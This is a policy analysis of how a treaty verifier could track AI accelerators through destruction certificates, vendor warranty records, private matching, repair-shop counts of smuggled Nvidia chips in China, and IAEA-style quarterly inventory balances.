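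For accelerators, the certificate should apply to the package, as the register entry does, because the package can still work after a technician snaps the circuit board in half. "Beyond economic repair" is also too weak a standard, because some unofficial shops repair damaged accelerators commercially.

| Treatment | What could survive | Should the entry close? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the label or erase the board's stored number | The whole accelerator | No |
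| Break the board | The package, with its processor and memory | No |
| Drill through the package | A second processor die or some of the memory | Only if the hole pattern hits every die |
| Shred the package into small pieces | Metals | Yes |

The draft would also monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory from the factory onward, so any memory salvaged from dead packages would be an unmonitored supply. It is unclear whether anyone could remove and reuse it economically, but shredding the whole package would prevent this at little extra cost.

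A destruction certificate would then need to record:

- the number of every package destroyed, and of the module that carried it
- the result of a final attestation, or of the attempt
- the method, date and place
- the names of the inspector and the recycler
- any parts that the recycler kept, and who received them

The final attestation matters most for working hardware. If an H100 attests its identity at the elimination site and goes straight into the shredder while an inspector watches, the operator has little chance to substitute a dead one. An A100 can't attest, so the inspector would have to compare its package and board with records made while it was in service. For newer boards that carry four GPUs, the inspector should count packages as they enter the shredder. Otherwise, one certificate for "one module" could close four entries while three working GPUs went elsewhere.

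## Checking declarations against vendor warranty records

Inspectors can watch a retired accelerator being shredded, but they can't attend each of the roughly 1,000 repairs that the example site reports every quarter. The best outside evidence for those repairs is the vendor's list of returned hardware. If a verifier compares the operator's declarations with that list by serial number, invented failures will show up as accelerators that the vendor never received. This check is a proposal, and it works only for hardware returned to an independent company. Published warranty totals can't replace it, because they are in dollars and cover much more than failed accelerators.

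### What vendors record about each return

A vendor has to know which unit is faulty, whether the warranty covers it and where to send a replacement. Its records should therefore contain most of what a verifier needs, but vendors' public documents mainly describe what the customer has to submit.

| Detail | Public documentation |
|---|---|
| Serial number and model | Supermicro requires both |
| Customer | Supermicro asks for invoice details |
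| Site | Unclear; the delivery address may be an office or depot |
| Fault | Supermicro asks for the reason, Nvidia for logs and test results |
| Outcome | MiTAC has a category for units with no fault |
| Replacement's serial number | Unclear |

Vendors that send a replacement before receiving the faulty unit will charge for it if the faulty unit never arrives, so they must have some way of linking the two. They may do this through the RMA number alone, without recording both serial numbers in one place. An agreement could require a standard record with all six details, the package number and the dates of receipt and shipment. If the chip still responds, the vendor should read the package number from it rather than rely on the sticker.

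### Matching the two lists

The verifier would repeat these steps each quarter:

1. The operator files its failure reports, with module and package numbers, shipping dates and RMA numbers.
2. The vendor files a list of the units it received and the replacements it shipped, without seeing the operator's reports.
3. The verifier puts all the serial numbers in one format. Where a vendor recorded only a server's number, the verifier looks up the modules inside it.
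4. It waits until 30 days after the quarter ends, so that units in transit have time to arrive.
5. It matches the lists by serial number, then tries the RMA numbers for any entries left over.

Suppose the example site reports 1,000 returns and the vendor reports 970. The verifier might find 955 serial numbers on both lists, 45 only on the operator's and 15 only on the vendor's. If the verifier then uses RMA numbers to match ten more modules whose serial numbers were mistyped, 35 and 5 remain. The verifier can now ask about those 40 accelerators individually, rather than about a difference of 30 between the totals.

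To find other errors, the verifier also compares the vendor's records of returned accelerators with those the operator lists as running, and the vendor's records of replacements with the whole register.

| Mismatch | Ordinary explanations | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failed, never returned | Operator kept or repaired it; warranty expired; carrier lost it | The module, or a receipt from the carrier or another repairer |
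| Returned, still listed as running | Late report; vendor has already sent it back | Attestation from the accelerator in that slot |
| Replacement shipped, never declared | Late report; unit is on a shelf; operator refused delivery | Proof of delivery, then the replacement itself |
| Service requested from an unexpected place | Central returns office; server maker made the request; unreported sale | The current holder's name and address |

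Accelerators that an operator reports as failed but never returns to the vendor deserve the most attention, because any invented failures would be among them. If an operator falsely reported 40 working accelerators as failed each year, too few to stand out in repair totals, matching declarations with warranty records would still leave about ten unmatched failures each quarter. The operator would have to produce a dead module for each, and the verifier would need to check some of those modules for false labels.

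An undeclared replacement is a working accelerator outside the register. If 1% of the example site's 4,000 yearly replacements went undeclared, the site would accumulate 16 unlisted accelerators, the draft treaty's threshold, in less than five months.

If the vendor has received a module that the operator still lists as running, the mismatch is more likely to be a clerical error, since operators gain little from listing hardware they no longer have. However, an operator could be running an unlisted accelerator under the returned module's number. If that accelerator is an H100, attestation would expose the swap because its key would not match the one on file.

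Service requests from unexpected places can reveal accelerators that left the register long ago, including any that an operator had reported as destroyed, though many of these requests will be false alarms. If someone in another country asks for help with a module whose entry closed with a destruction certificate, either the certificate is false or someone has copied the serial number. This check would mostly catch careless owners, because a careful one would use an independent repairer instead of the vendor.

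### Nvidia's and AMD's warranty spending

Neither Nvidia nor AMD publishes a list of individual returns, but both report how much they spend on warranties. Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026), an article in a trade newsletter, puts Nvidia's claims paid at $81 million in 2024 and $894 million in 2025. AMD's rose from $110 million to $238 million.

The $894 million matches Nvidia's filings, but it covers the four quarters ending in October 2025 rather than the calendar year. For the financial year ending January 25, 2026, Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives $957 million, up from $219 million the year before.

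The newsletter's figure for Nvidia's warranty reserve is wrong. A reserve is the amount that a company has set aside for claims it expects to pay. Warranty Week reports $8.22 billion at the end of 2025, whereas Nvidia reported $2.71 billion in October of that year. Adding the balances at the end of four successive quarters gives the newsletter's figure, in millions of dollars:

1,290 + 2,080 + 2,144 + 2,707 = 8,221

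This counts much of the same money several times. The newsletter's figure for AMD's reserve may have the same problem. If AMD began 2025 with $597 million in reserve, set aside $358 million more and paid out $238 million, it should have ended the year with $717 million, not the reported $1.05 billion.

Warranty Week also reports that Nvidia's claims rate, which is claims paid as a share of sales, rose from 0.17% in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90% in the fourth. Nvidia's filings confirm the 0.90% but not the 0.17%. The $147 million in claims that the newsletter lists for the first quarter was 0.37% of Nvidia's revenue. Later filings show that 0.90% was a one-quarter peak. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia spent $401 million on claims, or 0.42% of revenue (Nvidia, 2026).

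| Quarter ending | Spending on warranties and returns | Share of revenue | Reserve at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $147 million | 0.37% | $1.29 billion |
| April 2025 | $80 million | 0.18% | $2.08 billion |
| July 2025 | $156 million | 0.33% | $2.14 billion |
| October 2025 | $511 million | 0.90% | $2.71 billion |
| January 2026 | $210 million | 0.31% | $2.81 billion |
| April 2026 | $188 million | 0.23% | $2.95 billion |
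| July 2026 | $401 million | 0.42% | $2.94 billion |

### Why spending does not reveal the number of failures

To estimate from the dollar total how many accelerators failed, a verifier would need the average cost of a return, which Nvidia doesn't publish. The table divides the $957 million by each of three possible costs. The highest is the price of one H100 implied by the draft treaty's estimate of $500,000 for 16. The middle one is 29% of that price, because Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* puts the company's costs at about 29% of revenue. The lowest is an invented figure for a cheap repair.

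| Cost of each return | Number of returns |
|---|---|
| $31,250 | about 31,000 |
| $9,000 | about 106,000 |
| $3,000 | about 319,000 |

Even this tenfold range assumes that all the money went on accelerators, but most of the money Nvidia set aside was for a division that also sells network equipment and automotive systems. Nvidia's accounts also combine warranty claims with product returns. Most of its customers have no right to return working products, but Nvidia may approve returns for credit or refund. The total may also leave out some failures, because Nvidia sells hardware support contracts and may record the cost of repairs under them elsewhere.

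A sudden rise in warranty spending can come from one defective product. Nvidia's claims jumped between 2009 and 2011 because of faulty laptop chips it had made in 2007 and 2008, so a verifier who treated each year's spending as that year's failures would have misdated the failures. The $511 million Nvidia spent in one quarter of 2025 may also reflect a single problem, since spending fell by more than half in the next quarter. Nvidia warns in general terms that the complexity of its new systems could raise warranty costs.

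Warranty Week attributes the higher claims rate partly to tariffs and a memory shortage making repairs more expensive. That is plausible, but the rate would also rise if more units failed, and the published figures aren't enough to tell the two causes apart.

Fast growth distorts the rate in the other direction. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and many of the units that failed in 2026 were probably sold earlier. As a share of revenue a year earlier, the $401 million would be 0.86% instead of 0.42%. Both percentages are shares of revenue, so they can't be compared with an annual failure rate such as 4%, which is a share of all accelerators in use.

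### Returns that leave no independent record

Matching works best for new hardware, because older accelerators may no longer be under warranty. Warranty Week reports that Nvidia's warranties for end users last one to three years, and that some companies building boards around its chips extend coverage to five. Data-center contracts may have different terms. If coverage at the example site lasted three years, 40% of its accelerators would be too old to qualify. If accelerators of all ages failed at the same rate, the vendor might never learn of about 400 of the 1,000 failures each quarter.

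An operator planning to invent failures would choose accelerators from this older group. Keeping register entries open, as for any other repair, therefore matters most for these accelerators, and the verifier should be able to inspect the modules. The same applies to operators that do their own repairs. Their spare-part purchases are only weak evidence, because a purchase record doesn't show which accelerator received the part.

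Hardware still under warranty may have passed through several companies between the chip's maker and its user. Nvidia sells to cloud companies, but also to board makers, server makers, distributors and system integrators, and many users buy through these intermediaries. Nvidia estimates that in its 2026 financial year, hardware for users in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its data-center revenue from customers based in Taiwan. If Nvidia's records name the Taiwanese company as the customer, a return from Texas could appear to come from the wrong location.

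The verifier would therefore need server makers' records as well as Nvidia's. A few reporting agreements could cover much of the trade, because three direct customers accounted for 44% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its 2027 financial year. However, some of those customers may be cloud companies that operate the hardware themselves.

Some manufacturers also run their own chips. When Google removes a faulty TPU from one of its data centers, it is both the operator and the vendor, so comparing its two lists would only test whether its departments agree. Nvidia is also an operator to some extent, and its annual report shows that in January 2026 it held equipment, computing hardware and software that had cost $12.6 billion. For these companies, the verifier could get production records from the contractors that assemble the modules, but would have to rely on inspections and destruction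 certificates to check what happened to the modules later.

The vendor's nationality is a harder problem. Warranty Week cites figures showing that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for stand-alone GPUs, including gaming cards, in 2025, and AMD had about 7%. Both companies are American. China would have reason to doubt a US vendor's confirmation that a secret US project had returned 500 faulty accelerators, since the US government could have ordered the vendor to add them to its list of returns. The United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese manufacturer vouching for a Chinese operator.

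Server makers' and carriers' records would make such a fraud harder, because more companies would have to take part. But many server makers are in Taiwan, which China would hardly regard as neutral. A better safeguard would be to let inspectors from the other side examine a random sample of returned modules at the vendor's depot. If they examined 5% of 500 supposed returns, the vendor would have to produce 25 modules.

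### A neutral party or private matching

Vendors would also be reluctant to share their records because return rates show which products are unreliable. Operators might object because the records could reveal how many accelerators they have. Anyone who knew that 1% of a company's accelerators failed each quarter could infer from 1,000 returns in a quarter that it had about 100,000.

One solution is to give both lists to a neutral party, such as an auditing firm or the agreement's technical body. It would tell the verifier only about mismatches, and delete the lists once the mismatches were resolved. This is simple, and staff could recognize that two serial numbers differing by one character probably belong to the same module. But the neutral party would hold a detailed record of many companies' hardware, an obvious target for spies. Rival states might also struggle to agree on who was neutral.

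The alternative is private matching, in which the operator and vendor compare disguised serial numbers. Cryptographers call this private set intersection. One version would work as follows:

1. The operator and vendor use the same public formula to turn each serial number into a large number, h.
2. The operator raises each number on its list to a secret power, a. The vendor does the same to its own list with a different secret power, b.
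3. They exchange lists, keeping the rows in order, and each applies its own secret power to the other's list.
4. They send both lists to the verifier, which looks for codes that appear on only one of them.
5. The verifier asks for the serial numbers behind those rows and no others.

The codes match because the order of the two powers makes no difference:

(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which raising a number to a secret power is easy but working out that power from the result is impractical. Publishing the results of step 1 alone would be unsafe because serial numbers are too easy to guess.

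Which serial numbers to reveal depends on the comparison. For failure reports and replacements, the verifier needs to see those that appear on only one list. To find returned modules that the operator still lists as running, it needs those that appear on both. To check locations, the companies could repeat the match with the country added to each serial number. A module that matched by serial number alone but not with its country would have been returned from a different country from the one the operator declared.

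Private matching counts a mistyped serial number as a mismatch. If the operator mistyped 1% of 1,000 serial numbers, the verifier would see ten false mismatches on each list and have to ask about all 20. Reading the numbers electronically would prevent most of these errors, but this isn't possible for dead modules that have only a sticker. Matching also doesn't show whether the lists are true. Both companies should file a cryptographic commitment to their lists before the comparison, so that neither can change its list later to fit the other's.

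For companies in the same country or in allied states, a neutral auditor is probably better because it can resolve ordinary mistakes quickly. Private matching is worth the extra effort between rivals, since neither would hand over a full list.

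## Estimating undeclared stocks from unofficial repair in China

Vendor records cover only hardware that goes back to the vendor, and Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace the accelerators that US rules bar from China. Independent shops there repair them instead, and counting these repairs roughly indicates how many such accelerators are in use. Two firms' stated repair capacity implies between 93,000 and 210,000. Plausible changes to the assumptions move this estimate a lot, so it can justify questioning a declaration but cannot show that the declaration is false.

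### The repair trade

In July 2025 Reuters interviewed two repair firms in Shenzhen for a story that BNN Bloomberg ran as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. The firms said about a dozen small companies offered to repair Nvidia's AI chips. The two firms mostly repaired H100s, which the United States barred from China in September 2022, before the model's launch. They also repaired A100s and other models.

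The larger firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company for this work, and that company now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month. Its test room can hold 256 servers, so staff can check repaired chips in conditions like a customer's data center. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. The second firm moved from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It can repair up to 200 chips a month and charges about a tenth of the original selling price, or roughly $3,000 for an H100 at the draft treaty's estimated price.

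Buying, selling and repairing these chips is legal in China, though the firms asked Reuters not to name them. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives black-market prices of $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100, so the larger firm's fee is only about 3–6% of the cost of buying another.

Nvidia told Reuters that only it and its authorized partners can give customers the support they need. It called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a similar statement that Nvidia provides no service for diverted systems. But if the larger firm repairs hundreds of chips a month, many owners must find unofficial support good enough.

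### Why these repairs matter for a register

A verifier that compares failure reports with vendor records will question any accelerator that the operator reports as failed but the vendor never receives. In China, this would include every restricted chip reported as failed, so a missing vendor record would not help the verifier tell whether a failure was real. The verifier would need reports from the repair shops.

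A chip that one owner has written off as dead can also be reused by another. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware review outlet, describes independent shops that salvage chips from dead boards of banned GPUs. Some of the rebuilt cards have more memory than Nvidia's own versions. It is unclear how often shops do this with data-center modules.

Suppose an operator sells 100 dead modules as scrap and a shop repairs 60 of them. If the register had closed all 100 entries when the operator reported the failures, it would omit 60 working accelerators, nearly four times the draft treaty's threshold. Keeping each entry open until an inspector certifies destruction would prevent this.

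### From repairs to accelerators in use

If accelerators fail at a steady rate and owners have each failure repaired once, the number in use is:

accelerators in use = repairs per year ÷ annual failure rate

The two firms' combined maximum is 700 repairs a month, or 8,400 a year. The calculation below uses two failure rates, the 9% that comes from GPU and memory interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run and the 4% assumed for the example site:

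8,400 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 93,000

8,400 ÷ 0.04 = 210,000

Even the smaller number would matter under a lenient treaty. Based on the draft treaty's estimate of H100 speed, 93,000 H100s working together could reach the highest proposed training limit, 10²⁷ operations, in about four months. However, these chips probably belong to many separate owners.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The adjustments are illustrative, since nobody has published the real values.

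| Assumption | Repairs counted per year | In use at 9% | In use at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms at their stated maximum | 8,400 | 93,000 | 210,000 |
| Both firms work at half capacity | 4,200 | 47,000 | 105,000 |
| 30% of repairs are on legally bought chips | 5,880 | 65,000 | 147,000 |
| 20% are repeat repairs | 6,720 | 75,000 | 168,000 |
| Ten other firms each repair 100 a month | 20,400 | 227,000 | 510,000 |
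| Twelve firms each repair 500 a month | 72,000 | 800,000 | 1.8 million |

### Testing the assumptions

Both firms gave maximum figures and had reason to exaggerate them to attract customers. With eight accelerators per server, the test room could hold 2,048, about four months of repairs at the stated rate. The firm therefore has ample space to repair 500 a month, but this doesn't show that it gets that much work.

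Some of the repaired chips were probably bought legally. Nvidia had sold the A100 for more than two years before the 2022 ban. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia then made slightly weaker versions for China, the A800 and H800, until the United States banned those too in 2023. The firms say they mostly repair H100s, which would reduce the error from counting legal chips, but by an unknown amount.

Smuggled and undeclared chips are different categories, though, because China could declare all its smuggled H100s or leave legally bought A100s off its list. A verifier would have to estimate the total stock of each model, legal or not, and subtract what China had declared. Subtracting legal purchases makes sense only when comparing the result with estimates of smuggling.

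Repeat repairs inflate the estimate because one unreliable chip can be counted several times. Minor jobs inflate it too, since the services that Reuters lists include software testing and fan repair, and some of these would not count as failures in a large company's statistics. But owners keep some dead chips for parts or throw them away instead of having them repaired, which lowers the estimate.

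The failure rate could be much higher than 9%. Industry sources told Reuters that some H100s and A100s in China had run around the clock for years and were failing more often. They said an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, 20–50% of chips in a stock of mixed ages would need repair each year, and 8,400 repairs would imply only about 17,000 to 42,000 chips in use.

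That lifespan probably comes from people who mostly see broken hardware, and field data from large operators don't support such high failure rates. The lifespan could also imply a larger stock for the same 8,400 repairs. If chips rarely need repair in their first two years, and most of those in China arrived after 2023, few would have been due for repair by mid-2025.

Repairs by other firms could change the estimate most. TechRadar applied the larger firm's rate of 500 chips a month to about a dozen similar businesses and suggested that tens of thousands of faulty chips might pass through them. But the larger firm's rate is a poor basis for an average, since the only other firm with a known capacity can handle less than half as many. The count of a dozen comes from the two firms themselves and excludes any data centers that do their own repairs.

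Combining the adjustments gives a smuggled stock of anywhere from about 12,000 to 1.8 million chips. The stock is near the low end if the two firms work at half capacity, 30% of repairs are on legal chips, 20% are repeats and 20% of all chips need repair each year. It is at the high end with twelve firms each repairing 500 chips a month and a 4% annual failure rate. Most of the difference comes from the failure rate and the other firms' repairs, so better figures for those two would improve the estimate far more than an exact count from one shop.

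### Comparison with smuggling estimates

Other researchers have estimated the number of smuggled chips from sales listings, news reports and court cases. CNAS (2025), a study by the think tank Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities sellers gave implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the study calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

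Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines alleged cases of diversion with a model of resale inside China. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing capacity. Both *Diversion and resale* and *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, convert chips to H100-equivalents by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Chip counts are better for comparison with repairs, because each broken chip needs one repair regardless of its speed.

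| Source | Period | Chips smuggled, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000–800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000–1.0 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000–1.1 million |

These estimates rely partly on the same source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its range for sales per vendor largely from CNAS. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of diversion becomes known, and its range was 10% to 80%.

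The repair figures offer a partial check on Epoch AI's smuggling estimates because they come from different evidence. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that about 310,000 smuggled chips had reached China by mid-2025, assuming that year's arrivals were evenly spread. Those chips would need about 1,030 repairs a month at a 4% annual failure rate, and about 2,320 at 9%. The two firms Reuters interviewed would cover between 30% and 68% of that with their 700 repairs a month. Ten other firms could handle the rest by repairing 33 to 162 chips a month each, which is plausible for smaller businesses. The repair trade is therefore about the size Epoch AI's central estimate would suggest, but it would also fit a much smaller stock that failed more often.

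Trade and procurement records give much smaller totals or only hints. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a report from a US research group that studies illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS counted only chips named in documents, so its totals are a minimum.

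### What prosecutors have alleged

The largest criminal case, in which smugglers allegedly left replica machines behind, concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the company, and two other men. Gerut values the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion and reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. One of the other two men was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

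Epoch AI estimates that the case involves about 80,000 chips. The indictment specifically alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China, although other passages in it suggest that at least half of the full amount did.

Another 50,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations come from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, whereas Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A register should expose this kind of gap, but the gap doesn't show where the missing chips went.

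Together, the two cases make up more than 80% of the roughly 157,000 chips on the list. Epoch AI treated them as separate because Megaspeed did not appear to be the front company in the Supermicro indictment. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). If the cases overlap, the list counts some chips twice.

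Other prosecutions add little to the total. Gerut describes a Florida case in which 400 A100s allegedly went to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and law enforcement stopped two further shipments. In a case brought in March 2026, three men allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million and later tried to buy 500 more, but both deals failed. A verifier that added up the value of attempted orders would count hardware that never left the seller.

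### What has changed since July 2025

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the smuggling remark as his first acknowledgment that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled into China. His testimony makes it harder to attribute the repair trade to old legal stock, but it doesn't narrow the estimate of undeclared stocks.

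Huang said Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed and had not found proof that the company smuggled chips, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Changes in export rules have made repair counts harder to interpret. In mid-2025, an H100 in a Shenzhen workshop was almost certainly smuggled. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first H200s licensed since the United States relaxed its review policy arrived in August for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's US license is thought to allow up to 100,000 units, most of which must stay outside mainland China. A repair count from 2027 would therefore mix smuggled and licensed hardware unless the shops recorded each chip's serial number.

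The United States has tightened the rules for countries that smugglers use as transit points. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the rule to November 19 and notes an exclusion for US-headquartered companies if the exporter reports the transactions. Those reports could give a verifier a small part of the outside evidence it lacks for chips in these countries.

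The same rule restricts data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chair cited reports that Chinese developers were using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would rarely appear in a Chinese repair shop, so a repair count would miss them, as Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also does.

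Prices suggest that unofficial repair will remain worthwhile. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 sellers in Shenzhen were offering servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. When replacements cost this much, owners will pay to fix faults that would get a chip scrapped elsewhere. Repairs could then increase even if the number of chips did not.

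A list from the shops of the package numbers of the chips they repair would be much more useful than a better monthly total. This is a proposal, and the shops' customers would probably resist it. With the list, the verifier could check each repaired chip against the register without knowing any failure rate. If 300 of 1,000 repaired H100s were missing from every register, the verifier could try to trace those 300 chips back through sales records. It could not conclude that 30% of all H100s were undeclared, because owners of declared chips are more likely to use authorized repairers.

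## Reconciling the register each quarter and sampling it on site

Repair shops' lists can reveal accelerators that appear on no register. A verifier has to compare the operator's books with the hardware to find accelerators that are on a register but no longer at the site. Nuclear inspectors have long done this with uranium and plutonium. Accelerators should be easier to check because inspectors can count them instead of weighing them. A quarterly balance shows the size of any gap between the books and the hardware, but the verifier also needs prompt reports, random checks and evidence from outside the site to tell whether the gap is a clerical error or a diversion.

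### The balance equation

The verifier works out how many accelerators should be on site and compares the result with a count:

book stock = opening stock + receipts − documented departures

discrepancy = book stock − physical count

A departure is documented if someone other than the operator has confirmed it, such as a carrier, a repairer, a buyer or the inspector who signed a destruction certificate. A retired accelerator that is still in the loading bay counts as stock.

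The equation can't reveal accelerators that were never in the opening stock. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A company's register could balance at every declared site while the company runs some of these chips at an undeclared one.

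### How nuclear inspectors keep the same accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, keeps this kind of account for each "material balance area", which may be a whole nuclear plant or part of one. The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* asks states for three types of report. An inventory change report records each increase or decrease, a physical inventory listing records what the operator found when it took stock, and a material balance report combines the two. The agency calls any difference between the books and the stock "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

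MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the increases, Y the decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end.

A nonzero figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal at a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk, as powder or liquid, because every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2% in the material balance of a uranium enrichment plant, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store. Where the material consists of separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and the agency investigates any other figure as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake.

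Accelerators are items, so the stricter standard should apply to them. If a site with 105,200 accelerators had the 1% uncertainty of a reprocessing plant, the standard deviation would be about 1,050, and a shortfall of 300 could not be distinguished from measurement error. With serial numbers, the verifier can ask about each of the 300 accelerators that are unaccounted for.

### One quarter at the example site

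The example site begins the quarter with 105,000 accelerators, made up of 100,000 in use and 5,000 spares.

| Entry | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 105,000 |
| New accelerators received | +5,000 |
| Received back from repair, including exchanges | +900 |
| Sent for repair | −1,000 |
| Documented retirements | −4,700 |
| **Book stock** | **105,200** |
| Physical count | 104,900 |
| **Unexplained** | **300** |

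The 300 missing accelerators are nearly 19 times the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s. At the H100 speed the draft estimates, they could reach its training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days, so a hidden run could start and finish between two quarterly counts. Reaching 10²⁷ operations, the highest limit suggested in other proposals, would take them more than a century.

The verifier should keep a second balance for repairs. If 500 units were away at the start of the quarter, 1,000 more were sent out and 900 cases were closed, 600 cases remain open. Without this balance, an operator could make the site's books add up by recording missing accelerators as sent for repair.

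The net figure of 300 can also hide errors that cancel out. Matching by serial number might show that 345 listed accelerators can't be found and 45 on site aren't listed. A mistyped serial number would add one to each count, but so would an operator who filled a gap with unlisted hardware.

### Finding the innocent causes

The numbers in this table are invented, but each cause is an ordinary one.

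| Explanation | Accelerators | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the last days of the quarter and the report was late | 110 | A repairer's or buyer's receipt dated before the count |
| Entered from an invoice but still on the way to the site | 70 | The carrier's record, then the delivery |
| Entered twice after a repair | 50 | One package number under two module numbers |
| In a storeroom that the count missed | 40 | A visit to the storeroom |
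| None | 30 | Last attestation, restart logs, camera footage |

The first three corrections lower the book stock by 230, to 104,970. Including the storeroom raises the count to 104,940, which leaves a gap of 30 accelerators.

Dates are the best way to tell an honest explanation from an invented one. If a module left on day 88, the repairer or carrier probably made a record before anyone knew it would matter. An operator inventing a story afterwards has to create that record late or persuade another company to backdate it. The operator should therefore file its book stock, with the full list of serial numbers, before the count begins, so that it can't count first and then write departure reports to match the result. IAEA rules require a correction to identify the earlier entry it changes, and the same rule would stop an operator from quietly overwriting its list.

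It also matters which accelerators are missing. Spares make up about 5% of this site's stock, so if losses were random, only one or two of the 30 missing accelerators would be spares. If 25 were spares, the verifier should look harder at the storeroom. This would still be weak evidence of diversion, since spares on shelves are also easier to mislay than modules in running servers.

In nuclear accounting, the physical inventory that closes one period also opens the next. If a chip register copied this rule, the next quarter would open with 104,940 accelerators, and the missing 30 would drop out of the equation. The verifier should carry them forward on a separate list until someone finds them or proves what happened to them. The list would also expose slow losses. An operator that lost 15 accelerators every quarter would never exceed the threshold of 16 in a single balance, but it would have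 60 open entries after a year. The IAEA similarly adds up MUF over several periods.

### How often operators should report

Many of the discrepancies in a count come from reports that haven't arrived yet. If r accelerators leave each day and the operator reports every T days, the number of stale entries climbs from zero to rT and then falls back when the report arrives. The average is half the changes in one interval:

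average stale entries = r × T ÷ 2

The example site has 24,000 departures a year, or about 66 a day. The last column of the table shows the average number of stale entries an inspector would find in a random sample of 300 from a list of 100,000, even if the operator was honest.

| Reporting | Stale entries just before a report | Average | Stale entries in a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | about 5,920 | about 2,960 | about 9 |
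| Every 30 days | about 1,970 | about 990 | about 3 |
| Every 7 days | about 460 | about 230 | 0.7 |
| Within a day of each departure | at most 66 | at most 66 | at most 0.2 |

Monthly reports would therefore cut the average error by two-thirds and require eight more filings a year. Reporting each departure within a day would cut it by about 98% but require up to 24,000 reports. The main benefit of faster reporting is that an inspector who finds an accelerator missing can take its absence seriously. With quarterly reports, an inspector could easily overlook one illicit absence among nine innocent ones.

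Time spent preparing a report adds to the error. US nuclear operators have up to 30 days from the start of a physical inventory to file the resulting status report, according to the rule's text on CustomsMobile. If quarterly chip reports took the same 30 days, the average number of stale entries would rise from 2,960 to about 4,930.

The formula also assumes that entries change at a steady rate. If the site emptied a hall of 5,000 accelerators the day after filing a quarterly report, all 5,000 entries would be wrong for the next 89 days.

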